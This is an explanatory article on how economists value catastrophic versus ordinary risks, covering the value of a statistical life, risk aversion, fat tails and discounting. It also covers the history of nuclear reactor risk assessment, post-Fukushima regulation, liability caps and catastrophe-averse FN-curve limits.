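# Catastrophic and Ordinary Risk in Economic Analysis

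## How economists weigh ordinary risks, and what makes a risk catastrophic

In economics, a catastrophic risk is a risk of low or unknown probability whose loss would be large relative to the society that bears it. The usual examples are large asteroid impacts, severe pandemics and extreme climate change, and recent work adds advanced AI. A risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss, is called an existential risk. To decide how much to reduce a risk, governments mostly use methods that economists developed for ordinary risks, such as car crashes, workplace accidents and dirty air. An ordinary risk has a known frequency, and its losses are small relative to the economy and largely independent of one another. The main method is cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's costs and benefits in money, including the value of changes in the risk of death. Economists disagree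 about how far this method can be applied beyond ordinary risks.

### A road barrier

Suppose a highway agency can install a barrier on a road used by 100,000 drivers that would cut each driver's yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Nobody can tell which driver it will save, but the agency expects one fewer death each year, because 100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1. This calculation uses expected loss, the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability.

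To compare that one death with the cost of the barrier, the agency asks how much the drivers would pay for it. Say each would pay at most $100 a year. That maximum is the driver's willingness to pay (WTP). Dividing it by the reduction in risk gives $100 ÷ 1/100,000 = $10 million, the value of a statistical life (VSL). Together, the 100,000 drivers would pay $10 million a year, so the barrier is worth building if it costs $6 million a year but not if it costs $15 million.

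The name "value of a statistical life" (VSL) misleads people, because the VSL is a rate of exchange between money and small changes in the risk of death, not a price on any particular person. Economists estimate it from surveys and from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* contrasts it with the human capital approach, which counts only the production lost when someone dies and leaves out the other reasons people value staying alive.

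The $10 million is a round number. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The figure rises with prices and real incomes. Agencies don't always use such figures. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* reports that in January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency said it would stop assigning dollar values to the health benefits of cutting air emissions while it considered other techniques. The agency said the practice conveyed more certainty than it deserved.

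The barrier calculation is reliable partly because highway agencies can measure crash frequencies from long records. Crashes are also largely independent, which lets insurers pool the risk. If 10 million drivers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a crash each year, and each holds a $1 million life policy, the insurer expects 1,000 deaths and $1 billion in claims. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year strays from the average, is only about 32 deaths. An annual premium of $100 per driver, plus a little for bad years and overheads, is enough.

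The barrier is also small relative to people's incomes. A driver who pays $100 out of an income of $60,000 lives as she did before, and an extra dollar is worth as much to her as it was. So the agency can add up dollars across people without asking whether the project has changed what a dollar is worth to them.

### Where the conditions fail

If the same 10 million policyholders all live or die together, each still runs a risk of 1 in 10,000, and the expected toll is still 1,000 deaths a year. But in 9,999 years out of 10,000 nobody dies, and in the remaining year everyone dies and the insurer owes $10 trillion. Pandemics are partly like this. Hammitt points out in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19* (2020) that individual risks of dying of COVID-19 move together because they all depend on how well society controls the spread. Insurers cope with a hurricane by selling part of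 the risk to reinsurers in other parts of the world, but they can't do this with a worldwide loss. Standard cost-benefit analysis treats the two pools the same because it multiplies expected deaths by the VSL, and Rheinberger and Treich call it catastrophe neutral for that reason in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2016).

A loss can also be large enough to change how much each dollar matters to people. The American judge Richard Posner, in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, assumed that catastrophic climate change would permanently reduce GDP by 20 percent. People who have lost a fifth of their income feel the loss of another dollar more than they would have before.

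Some risks have no track record. In one scenario in Posner's book, a particle collider creates a form of matter that converts the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists have never observed stable matter of that kind, so nobody can estimate the probability by dividing the number of past accidents by years of operation.

Irreversibility, as in the loss of a continental ice sheet, adds a reason to wait. Suppose a project is worth $10 million but has a 10 percent chance of destroying something worth $80 million. The expected gain is $10 million − $8 million = $2 million, so the project passes a plain expected-loss test. Now suppose that a delay costs $1 million and reveals whether the harm is real. An agency that waits builds nine times in ten, for an expected gain of 0.9 × $10 million − $1 million = $8 million. If the agency could repair the damage cheaply after building, the advantage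 of waiting would mostly disappear. Economists have called this added reason to wait the irreversibility effect since work by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher in 1974.

Catastrophic risks may also offer no repeated events to learn from. A highway agency that misjudges a barrier learns of its mistake from the next few years of crash figures. A 10-kilometre asteroid hits the Earth about once every 50 to 100 million years, according to estimates collected in *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of Posner's book. Such an impact could also leave no survivors to learn from it.

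A risk can have some of these features and lack others. People can't learn about giant asteroid impacts by trial and error, but astronomers can estimate the odds of one by tracking objects in space and studying old impacts. Parson regards asteroid impacts as the only one of Posner's four main risks whose odds can be measured objectively.

### Two definitions of catastrophe

Posner defines catastrophic risks by their size. He considers risks whose worst case could end advanced civilization, humanity or all life on Earth, and he excludes earthquakes, volcanoes and natural pandemics as too small. Parson objects that Posner does not apply this threshold consistently, because the catastrophes Posner later prices range from a 20 percent loss of world GDP to the destruction of the planet. Parson would set the threshold at the end of advanced civilization.

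Rheinberger and Treich compare risks that have the same expected number of deaths by how widely the possible death tolls spread around it, without drawing a line between ordinary and catastrophic risks. Risk A is more catastrophic than risk B if A is a mean-preserving spread of B, meaning that it shifts probability from the middle of the range towards the extremes without changing the average. In symbols, E[f(A)] ≤ E[f(B)] for every concave function f of the death toll.

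The US President and Vice President, for example, avoid travelling together. If each flight has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash, then on a shared plane the chance that both die is one in a million. On separate planes, the chance that exactly one dies is about two in a million, and the chance that both die is one in a trillion. The expected toll is two deaths per million trips either way, but the shared flight is the more catastrophic choice because it makes losing both a million times more likely.

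This definition is precise, but it doesn't fit the ordinary meaning of "catastrophic" well. A risk to only two people can count as the more catastrophic one, while an asteroid and a car crash can't be ranked against each other unless their expected deaths are equal. Counting deaths also misses a collapse of civilization that most people survive. Posner's definition captures scale but gives little help with risks below its threshold. Measuring a loss relative to the society that bears it also accounts for scale, without a single fixed threshold. A dam failure that could drown a town of 5,000 is a catastrophic risk for the town but an ordinary one for a country of 300 million that can pay to rebuild it. These definitions don't settle whether society should spend more to prevent deaths that occur together than the same number that occur separately, a preference economists call catastrophe aversion.

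### Why a large loss weighs more than its size

As Rheinberger and Treich describe it, climate economists model catastrophes much as they model any other risk to consumption. They imagine one representative person who dislikes risk. The standard way to write her dislike down is CRRA utility, short for constant relative risk aversion:

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ln c when γ = 1

Here c is consumption and γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. The next dollar is worth c^(−γ), so halving consumption multiplies that dollar's value by 2^γ. The table shows this calculation for a 50 percent loss. Someone with a γ of zero cares only about the expected loss.

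| Relative risk aversion (γ) | Value of an extra dollar after consumption halves (before = 1) | One 50% loss equals this many 1% losses | Share of consumption worth paying to remove a 1% chance of a 50% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 0.50% |
| 1 | 2 | 69 | 0.69% |
| 2 | 4 | 99 | 0.99% |
| 4 | 16 | 229 | 2.23% |

For γ = 2, the last column comes from setting the utility after a guaranteed payment x equal to the expected utility of living with the risk. This gives 1/(1−x) = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.01, so x is 0.99 percent.

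The choice of γ hardly matters for ordinary risks. A 1 percent loss weighs less than 2 percent more at γ = 4 than at γ = 1, but a 90 percent loss weighs about 145 times as much. The evidence doesn't narrow γ much. Hammitt cites a review in which the lowest estimates of relative risk aversion are around one and many exceed five. At γ of 1 or more, utility also falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, and Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem" about climate risk relies partly on this property.

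### Fat tails and distant losses

How much extreme outcomes matter also depends on how quickly they become rarer as they grow. Their probability falls quickly in a thin-tailed distribution and slowly in a fat-tailed one, such as a power law. Suppose two hazards each have a 1 in 100 chance of causing more than $1 billion of damage in a year. If the first follows an exponential distribution, which is thin-tailed, its chance of exceeding $10 billion is 1 in 100 billion billion. If the second follows a power law in which a tenfold loss is a hundred times rarer, its chance is 1 in 10,000. An analyst with thirty years of data could easily fail to tell the two apart. If a tenfold loss is at most ten times rarer, the tail is fat enough that the expected loss is infinite.

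The worst possible outcomes of a risk need not account for most of its expected loss. In the estimates Parson gathers, asteroids cause an expected 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, nearly all from the largest and rarest impacts. But for climate change and bioterrorism, he thinks that mid-range outcomes, which are bad but would not end civilization, may contribute more to expected loss than the extremes.

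Many catastrophes lie far in the future, so the present value of their damage depends on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which analysts scale down future costs and benefits. At a discount rate r, a loss F that occurs t years from now has a present value of F/(1+r)^t. At 3 percent, $1 million of damage a century from now has a present value of about $52,000; at 1 percent, about $370,000. Parson reports that Posner used 3 percent to convert his permanent 20 percent loss of US GDP into a present loss of $67 trillion. That is equivalent to losing about $2 trillion a year forever, which at 1 percent would have a present value of about $200 trillion.

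Economists often set the discount rate with the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + γg, where ρ is pure impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. A higher γ gives large losses more weight. It also gives distant losses less weight as long as the economy grows, but a catastrophe that ends growth removes the reason for this extra discounting.

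### Stretching the value of a statistical life

Constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility measures the harm from lost consumption, but catastrophes also kill people. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, convert a mass loss of life into the drop in consumption that would do equal harm, using the value of a statistical life (VSL) to value the lives lost. Any problems with using the VSL for deaths on that scale therefore also affect their conversion.

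The evidence for the VSL comes from small personal risks. A typical policy cuts a person's yearly risk by something like 1 in 10,000. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic*, a modelling study of COVID-19, deals with changes of nearly 1 in 100 in a single year, several orders of magnitude above what US regulators usually value this way. Multiplying a 1 in 100 change by a VSL of $10 million gives $100,000, more than a person with $60,000 can pay. Cardoso and Dahis explain in *Calculating the economic value of non-marginal mortality risk reductions* that this multiplication is a fair approximation for small changes but inaccurate for large ones, because it holds constant a rate that applies only at the margin.

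Hammitt works out what the standard theory implies instead. In that theory,

VSL = (utility if alive − utility if dead) / (expected utility of one more dollar)

Two things happen as someone buys more safety. She gets poorer, so each further dollar hurts more and the VSL falls. She also becomes likelier to live and miss the money, and that lowers it a little further. How fast the VSL falls depends on its wealth elasticity, the percentage by which it changes when wealth changes by 1 percent. With an elasticity of 1, and no value on money left to heirs, the most she would pay for a cut x in her risk is

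v = w × [1 − (1 + x/s)^(−sV/w)]

where w is her wealth, s her initial chance of surviving the year and V her initial VSL. Hammitt sets w at $60,000, s at 0.99 and V at $10 million.

| Cut in this year's risk of death | Simple multiplication by $10 million | Hammitt, elasticity 1 | Elasticity 3 | Elasticity 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $992 | $976 | $925 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $9,210 | $8,040 | $5,810 |
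| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $48,600 | $31,100 | $15,900 |

Most studies put the elasticity at about 1 or below, and a few go as high as 3, so the last column is well outside the evidence. On these figures, simple multiplication is fine for cuts in risk of up to about 1 in 1,000, but it overstates the value of a 1-in-100 cut by a factor of two or three.

Hammitt thinks even the corrected numbers look high. An American household on about $60,000 a year spends $18,600 on housing and $7,200 on food, and he finds it implausible that it would pay $48,600 to remove a 1 percent risk. One explanation is that people keep a mental budget for safety and won't take money from their other budgets to add to it. Another is that the model is right, and people facing death would spend nearly everything.

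Other considerations raise the value. People dread some risks more than others and dislike unknown odds. During the 2003 SARS epidemic in Taiwan, a survey produced VSLs roughly 1.5 to 6 times those from an earlier survey there on fatal lung disease from air pollution. Hammitt leaves open whether such answers are considered judgments or panic. The answers also concern tiny risks, a few in 100,000 a month before allowing for the chance of recovery, so applying the dread premium to a 1 percent risk is another extrapolation. A person already in great danger also has a higher VSL, because she loses little by giving up money she may not live to spend.

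In the standard model, what a person would pay to reduce her own risk of death doesn't depend on whether other people die at the same time. If she would value survival less without them, the usual value of a statistical life (VSL) is too low for a shared disaster. Whether the usual VSL is too high or too low therefore depends on the case. For a 1 percent risk, people's limited budgets make it too high, probably by at least half, but dread or the loss of others could cancel that out.

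The extrapolation is most extreme for extinction. Posner cut the VSL a hundredfold for risks below one in a million. Parson rejects the cut because, under consistent theories of choice, the VSL is constant for all small risks, typically those below about 1 in 1,000, and can vary only above that. With the cut, Posner priced an asteroid that kills everyone at $600 trillion, doubling 6 billion deaths to allow for future lives and valuing each at $50,000. Rheinberger and Treich report another figure from the same book, $336 quadrillion for extinction in the year 2100, based on 12 billion people at $28 million each. That VSL was deliberately set high to reflect the horror of the event. The second price is 560 times the first. Drivers' payments for barriers can't show which is closer to the truth, because they reflect what living people would pay for their own safety and leave out everyone who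 would never be born.

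## How nuclear regulators weigh reactor accidents

Nuclear regulators can't estimate the probability of a meltdown by counting past ones, as a highway agency can with crashes, because meltdowns are too rare. By 1975 commercial water-cooled reactors in the United States had run for a combined total of only about 200 years, and none had melted down. Officials still wanted a probability, so engineers calculated one from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still uses this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, to help decide which safety improvements are worth their cost.

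### Building a probability from parts

Reactor fuel still produces heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split atoms keep decaying. If cooling then fails for long enough, the core melts and can release radioactive material. The core damage frequency is the expected number of such accidents per reactor-year.

Analysts estimate the probability of a reactor accident with two kinds of diagram. An event tree begins with an initial failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree takes one of those systems and traces its failure back to combinations of broken parts and human errors.

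Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. The emergency cooling system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and one valve that both depend on. Each pump fails 1 time in 100 and the valve 1 time in 10,000. If the pumps fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000, so the whole system fails about 2 times in 10,000. A pipe break followed by failed cooling would therefore happen about once in 5 million reactor-years (1/1,000 × 2/10,000). Analysts repeat this calculation for every accident sequence they can identify and add up the frequencies.

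Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed the first full-scale assessment of reactor accident risk, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400. Officials hoped for a reassuring answer. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a contractor in the 1960s could conclude only that a reactor would have a major accident at most once in 500 years of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 reactors could have up to two major accidents a year.

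Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. To estimate the harm, they worked through 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and exposed population. They concluded that most melts would do little damage outside the plant.

| Chance per reactor per year | Property damage outside the plant |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | Under $1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $150 million |
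| 1 in 1 million | About $1 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | $14 billion, the largest estimate |

These figures imply an expected loss of only a few thousand dollars per reactor per year, in the prices of the time. The team estimated that 100 reactors together had a 1 in a million chance each year of an accident that quickly killed 1,000 or more people, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many.

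### The dispute over WASH-1400

In 1977, after Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings about the study, the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound but found serious faults in how Rasmussen's team had applied it.

One fault was the treatment of failures with a common cause. In the example above, suppose one pump failure in ten comes from something that disables both pumps, such as a flood. Both pumps then fail about 1 time in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, and the whole cooling system becomes about six times as likely to fail. Engineers often lack the data to estimate what fraction of failures have a common cause.

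An analyst also cannot prove that the event and fault trees include every route to a meltdown. WASH-1400, the study by Rasmussen's team, concluded that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk, but Lewis and colleagues weren't convinced. In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had started a fire that disabled much of the emergency cooling. The operators improvised and kept the core cool. WASH-1400 did not account for improvisation, so its errors overstated the risk in some places and understated it in others.

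Lewis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the margins of error, which Rasmussen's team had put at a factor of about five either way, were much too narrow. They also found the report so hard to follow that outsiders could not properly check it. Defenders of the estimate replied that the results were at most four times too optimistic and probably too pessimistic. Their paper, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, drew on earlier reviews by the utilities' research institute.

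In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and stopped treating the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. The policy statement, which NRC chairman Hendrie (1979) sent to Congress, still supported wider use of the study's methods. Staff could use its probabilities to compare designs, but not as the main basis for a decision.

### Five melted cores

Ten weeks later a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as important risks, and Lewis and colleagues had criticized the NRC for neglecting these risks. A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded in 1986. In 2011 three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan melted down after a tsunami cut off their power.

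That makes five melted cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. The UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA (2026), lists 417 operating reactors whose ages add up to about 13,900 years, and closed reactors account for the rest. The table compares this record with the WASH-1400 rate, assuming that melts occur independently at a constant rate.

| Record | Reactor-years (approximate) | Melts expected at 1 in 20,000 | Actual melts | Chance of at least that many |
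|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States only | 4,000 | 0.2 | 1 | 18% |
| World, Fukushima as one accident | 20,000 | 1 | 3 | 8% |
| World, Fukushima as three | 20,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.4% |

Only the last row is strong evidence against the estimate, and it treats three reactors hit by the same tsunami as three independent accidents. The world rows also include Chernobyl, whose Soviet design WASH-1400 did not cover. The US row fits the study's scope best, but Balch & Bingham's *NRC Proposes Key Changes to Reactor Licensing Regulations* (2026) gives a total of almost 4,000 reactor-years by the end of 2025, which is too few to test a rate of 1 in 20,000. Including partial melts, such as those at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, would strengthen the evidence against the estimate by bringing the count to eleven.

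The record is harder to reconcile with the claim that large releases of radioactivity are much rarer than core melts. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) takes 1 in 100,000 reactor-years as a cautious industry figure for such releases. At that rate, about 0.1 releases would have been expected by 2012, but there were two to four, depending on how one counts Fukushima.

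### Frequencies from a handful of accidents

After Fukushima, several researchers tried to infer the risk from the accident record alone. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years, five times the WASH-1400 rate. At that rate, 417 reactors would have about 1.1 melts per decade. The chance of a decade without a melt would still be about one in three, so new evidence arrives slowly.

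These studies disagree partly about what to count. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) reports that the historical frequency of an accident in a random five-year period is 14 percent at level 7, the top of the international scale, and 67 percent at level 4 or above, but neither figure is a rate of core melts.

Researchers also disagree about whether the industry learns. Rose and Sweeting found little or no learning, depending on the database. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette compiled data on 174 accidents at reactors and other nuclear facilities for *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015). They found that the rate of accidents costing more than $20 million had fallen since the 1970s, dropping sharply after Chernobyl, then levelling off at 0.002 to 0.003 a year per reactor. Their larger sample makes the trend easier to see, but a fall in moderately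 expensive accidents need not mean an equal fall in meltdowns.

The standard statistical model assumes that the timing of each accident is independent of earlier ones. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014), in *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents*, found that this assumption fails once the data include less serious accidents. They preferred a model that lets the accident rate change over time and gives recent years more weight. In an earlier version of the paper, *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (2012), the Fukushima accident raised the model's estimated chance of a meltdown in the following year tenfold. An estimate that rises that much after one accident depends heavily on how much weight the model gives to recent events.

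Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, argued that the accident record rules out the industry's risk estimates with high confidence. According to Wheatley and colleagues, risk-assessment specialists reply that many assessments cover only normal operation or failures that start inside the plant, so critics shouldn't compare them with the whole record. This is a fair defence of the method, but a regulator who wants the total risk from a reactor can't use an estimate that leaves out earthquakes and floods.

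Expected loss also depends on how large accidents are. Wheatley and colleagues found that after 1980 the cost of the median accident fell by a factor of about 3.5, while the tail of the distribution became fatter. In their power law, a loss ten times as large is only about 3.5 times rarer, so the expected loss is infinite unless the analyst sets a maximum. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60 percent of the damage in their data. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* gives a mean loss of $1.5 billion a year worldwide if Fukushima is the worst possible accident, and $5.5 billion if the worst is ten times as costly. The lower figure is nearly $4 million per reactor per year, compared with the few thousand dollars implied by WASH-1400. Inflation and the inclusion of damage to the plant itself explain some of the gap, but probably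 not most of it.

### Near-accidents

Regulators can get more evidence from accidents that almost happened. In precursor analysis, they take a real failure, enter it into the event tree as a fact and recalculate the chance of a meltdown. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives the example of an emergency coolant pump that turns out to have been broken.

Suppose one of the two pumps in the earlier example was out of order for six months. The chance of a pipe break in that time was 1 in 2,000, and if a pipe had broken, cooling would have failed about 1 time in 100, so the risk of core damage was 1 in 200,000. With both pumps available, the risk over six months would have been 1 in 10 million. The NRC, which has run a precursor programme since 1979, generally classes an event as a precursor if the conditional probability of core damage is at least 1 in a million.

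The Three Mile Island accident had a forerunner. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and they closed off the leak after about 20 minutes. Nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island, who faced the same problem 18 months later.

Precursors give analysts hundreds of events to study instead of five. But the conditional probabilities come from the same event trees, so they don't account for anything the trees leave out. An analyst who had not considered that a tsunami could flood every backup generator would not have seen one flooded generator as a step towards three meltdowns.

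### What a safety improvement is worth

Suppose a plant change would cut the core damage frequency by 1 in 100,000 a year, and a core melt would cost $100 billion. The expected saving is $100 billion × 1/100,000 = $1 million a year. If the plant will run for 20 more years, the change is worth $20 million before discounting. At a discount rate of 3 percent it is worth about $15 million, and at 7 percent about $11 million. If the true reduction in risk were five times larger, each of these values would be too.

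The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) backfit rule limits its power to demand changes at plants it has already licensed. The NRC must normally show that a change would substantially increase the overall protection of the public and that the increase justifies the cost. Cost doesn't excuse a plant from changes that the NRC considers necessary for adequate protection or that bring the plant into compliance with existing rules.

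The NRC puts radiation into the same units as the cost by assigning a dollar value to each person-rem. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and person-rem measure the sum of everyone's doses. Since 2022 the value has been $5,200, which the NRC calculated by multiplying a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $9 million by a risk of 5.8 in 10,000 per rem. The earlier value, from 1995, was $2,000. An accident with a total dose of 5 million person-rem now counts as $26 billion of harm to health, up from $10 billion. Analysts add the costs of evacuation, contaminated land and lost power separately.

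This calculation assumes that risk is proportional to dose, so that giving 0.01 rem to each of a million people does as much harm as giving 1 rem to each of 10,000. It also gives no extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, although some countries set separate limits for such accidents.

### Filtered vents after Fukushima

Fukushima's reactors had small containment buildings of the Mark I design, which many American boiling-water reactors share. When a core overheats, steam and hydrogen build up inside the containment, and operators may have to release the pressure through a vent. The engineer Doug True explained in an interview quoted by Power Magazine that operators at Fukushima struggled to open the vents, and that hydrogen explosions followed. The NRC ordered sturdier vents in 2012. Its staff then considered whether plants with Mark I and the similar Mark II containments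 should also have filters to trap much of the radioactive material before it left the building.

A filter reduces the damage from a meltdown but not its likelihood, and most of the benefit goes to people living nearby rather than to the plant's owner. The NRC estimated that a filter would cost up to $15 million, according to Power Magazine, while others put the equipment at $30 million. At the WASH-1400 rate, a reactor with 20 years left has a 1 in 1,000 chance of melting down, so a $15 million filter would break even, before discounting, if it prevented $15 billion of damage in a meltdown. At a rate of 1 in 100,000 per year, it would have to prevent $75 billion, and at Rose and Sweeting's rate, less than $3 billion.

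In the staff paper SECY-12-0157 of November 2012, the NRC staff recommended filters for the vents of Mark I and II containments, even though the benefits they could express in dollars were less than the cost. The staff argued in slides that quantitative and qualitative factors together best supported filters. The qualitative factors were that these containments are vulnerable, that severe accidents are hard to predict, and that a filter works regardless of how the rest of the plant responds. Industry and the NRC's own advisory committee on reactor safety preferred to set a performance standard and let each plant choose how to meet it. The staff thought this would work but take too long (Kearney, 2012, *NRC Staff Recommends Filters for BWR Mark I and II Vents*).

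The commissioners were wary of the reasoning. According to an NRC memorandum, they asked before voting for a list of earlier cases in which staff had used qualitative arguments to justify a change that the numbers did not support. If such arguments can always override the cost test, the test no longer restrains the regulator. But the test depends on a core damage frequency that may be wrong by a factor of five or more, and an error of that size could reverse the result here. The staff would have had a stronger case if they had shown how high the frequency would have to be for the filters' benefits to exceed their cost, and how likely it was to be that high.

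In March 2013 the commissioners ordered that 31 reactors be fitted with vents that would work in a severe accident. They put off a decision on filters and gave the staff a year to prepare the technical case for a possible rule (ENR, *NRC Moves on a Post-Fukushima Recommendation*). The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby, praised the delay. Only the chairwoman, Allison Macfarlane, supported an immediate order for filters, according to *NRC commissioners vote down their staff recommendation*, by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear. The staff later called the rule unnecessary, and in 2015 the Commission dropped it.

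### The rules in 2026

Policy has since moved further towards cutting the cost of regulation. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to rewrite much of its rulebook. The order called for "stringent thresholds" for design changes during construction, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*. It also told the agency to reconsider its assumption that radiation risk is proportional to dose. Without that assumption, it would make little sense to apply a single value per person-rem to very small doses, which can make up much of the total dose in a large accident.

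In July 2026 the agency proposed new rules on radiation protection and reactor licensing. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in an NRC announcement that the licensing proposal removes "unnecessary conservatism". The American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* reports that the proposal would also make possible 40-year licence renewals and eventually 100 years of operation. Longer operation would make safety improvements worth more. At a 3 percent discount rate, the plant change above is worth $23 million if the plant has 40 years left, compared with $15 million if it has 20.

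Both proposals were still pending on September 1, 2026, with final rules due in February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). In March, the NRC had completed Part 53, a separate set of licensing rules for new reactors. It also planned to issue a rule at the end of September rescinding functions of the advisory committee that took part in the filter dispute.

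### Who pays for a large accident

WASH-1400 began because in 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, wanted evidence for Congress on whether to renew the Price-Anderson Act. This 1957 law limits what the nuclear industry must pay the public after an accident. Congress most recently renewed it in 2024, extending it to the end of 2065.

The act provides two layers of cover. Each large plant must buy $500 million of private insurance. If claims exceed that, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, at no more than about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors in the pool, the two layers total roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, and Congress must decide how to compensate anyone still unpaid. The NRC's proposed rule for very small reactors would amend the regulations that implement this system, according to the Health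 Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules and HPS Section Assignments* (2026). The final rule is due in January 2027.

In 2023 the Japanese government estimated that Fukushima would cost 23.4 trillion yen, about $160 billion. But 8 trillion yen of this was for dismantling the plant, which Price-Anderson doesn't cover. The remaining 15.4 trillion yen, for compensation, decontamination and waste storage, was a little over $100 billion, more than six times the American liability cap.

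Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators don't pay for insurance against losses above it. If an accident costs the public $100 billion, about $84 billion is above the cap. At a rate of 1 such accident in 100,000 reactor-years, the uncovered expected loss is $840,000 per reactor per year. At 1 in 20,000, the rate if Fukushima is counted as the only such accident in the world's operating record, it is $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per megawatt-hour for a large reactor. Critics also argue that operators who won't bear the full loss have too little reason to buy safeguards against it, such as filtered vents.

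Defenders point out that the industry, not the taxpayer, pays for both layers, and that each operator has a stake in its competitors' safety because it must help pay for their accidents. They also argue that a company can't pay out more than it owns. Japanese law set no cap on the liability of Fukushima's operator, yet the company couldn't meet the claims without state support. Removing the American cap might therefore bankrupt an operator without fully compensating the victims.

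This last argument shows that unlimited liability doesn't guarantee payment, but the public still carries the uncovered risk. The cap is therefore a subsidy to the extent that operators could otherwise have paid or bought more cover. At 50 cents per megawatt-hour, the subsidy would be small compared with the price of electricity. But that figure is based on a worst case of $100 billion, and if the tail is as fat as Wheatley and colleagues found, most of the expected loss could come from accidents larger than any so far. Raju takes the industry's position in debates over liability as a sign that it, too, doubts its own low estimates. That inference is weak, because a company might reasonably want a cap on even a very unlikely loss that would destroy it.

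## Whether many deaths at once count for more than the same number spread out

Suppose a regulator can prevent either one certain death or a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths. The expected loss is one death in each case, so a regulator who goes by expected loss would pay the same to prevent either. A regulator who would pay more to prevent the chance of 1,000 deaths is catastrophe averse, and one who would pay more to prevent the certain death is what Rheinberger and Treich call catastrophe accepting.

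They quote a larger example from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compares 200 certain deaths with a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths. Sunstein would deal with the small chance first, because he thinks losing two-thirds of the US population would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. Regulators in several European countries apply a similar preference to accidents that could kill ten or a hundred.

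### Limits on frequency and deaths

These regulators use FN curves, which plot, for each number N, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Suppose a chemical plant is expected to have a fire that kills 10 people once in 200,000 years and a toxic release that kills 100 once in 20 million years. The curve's height at 100 deaths is 1 in 20 million. At 10 deaths it is the sum of the two frequencies, about 1 in 198,000, because both accidents kill at least 10.

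The regulator compares the curve with a limit line:

F(N) ≤ C / N^α

Here F(N) is the frequency of accidents with at least N deaths, C sets the height of the line, and α sets its steepness. If α is 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, so the limit is neutral between large and small accidents. According to *Flood risk evaluation*, the Netherlands has used a C of 1 in 1,000 and an α of 2 for industrial installations, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer.

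| Deaths in the accident | Highest frequency within the Dutch line | Expected deaths at that frequency | Implied weight on each death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million years | 1 in 100,000 years | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion years | 1 in 1 million years | 100 |

The line allows a tenth as many expected deaths from 100-death accidents as from 10-death accidents, so it in effect gives each death in the larger accident ten times the weight. One accident that kills 100 people counts as much as 100 accidents that kill 10 each, or 1,000 people in total.

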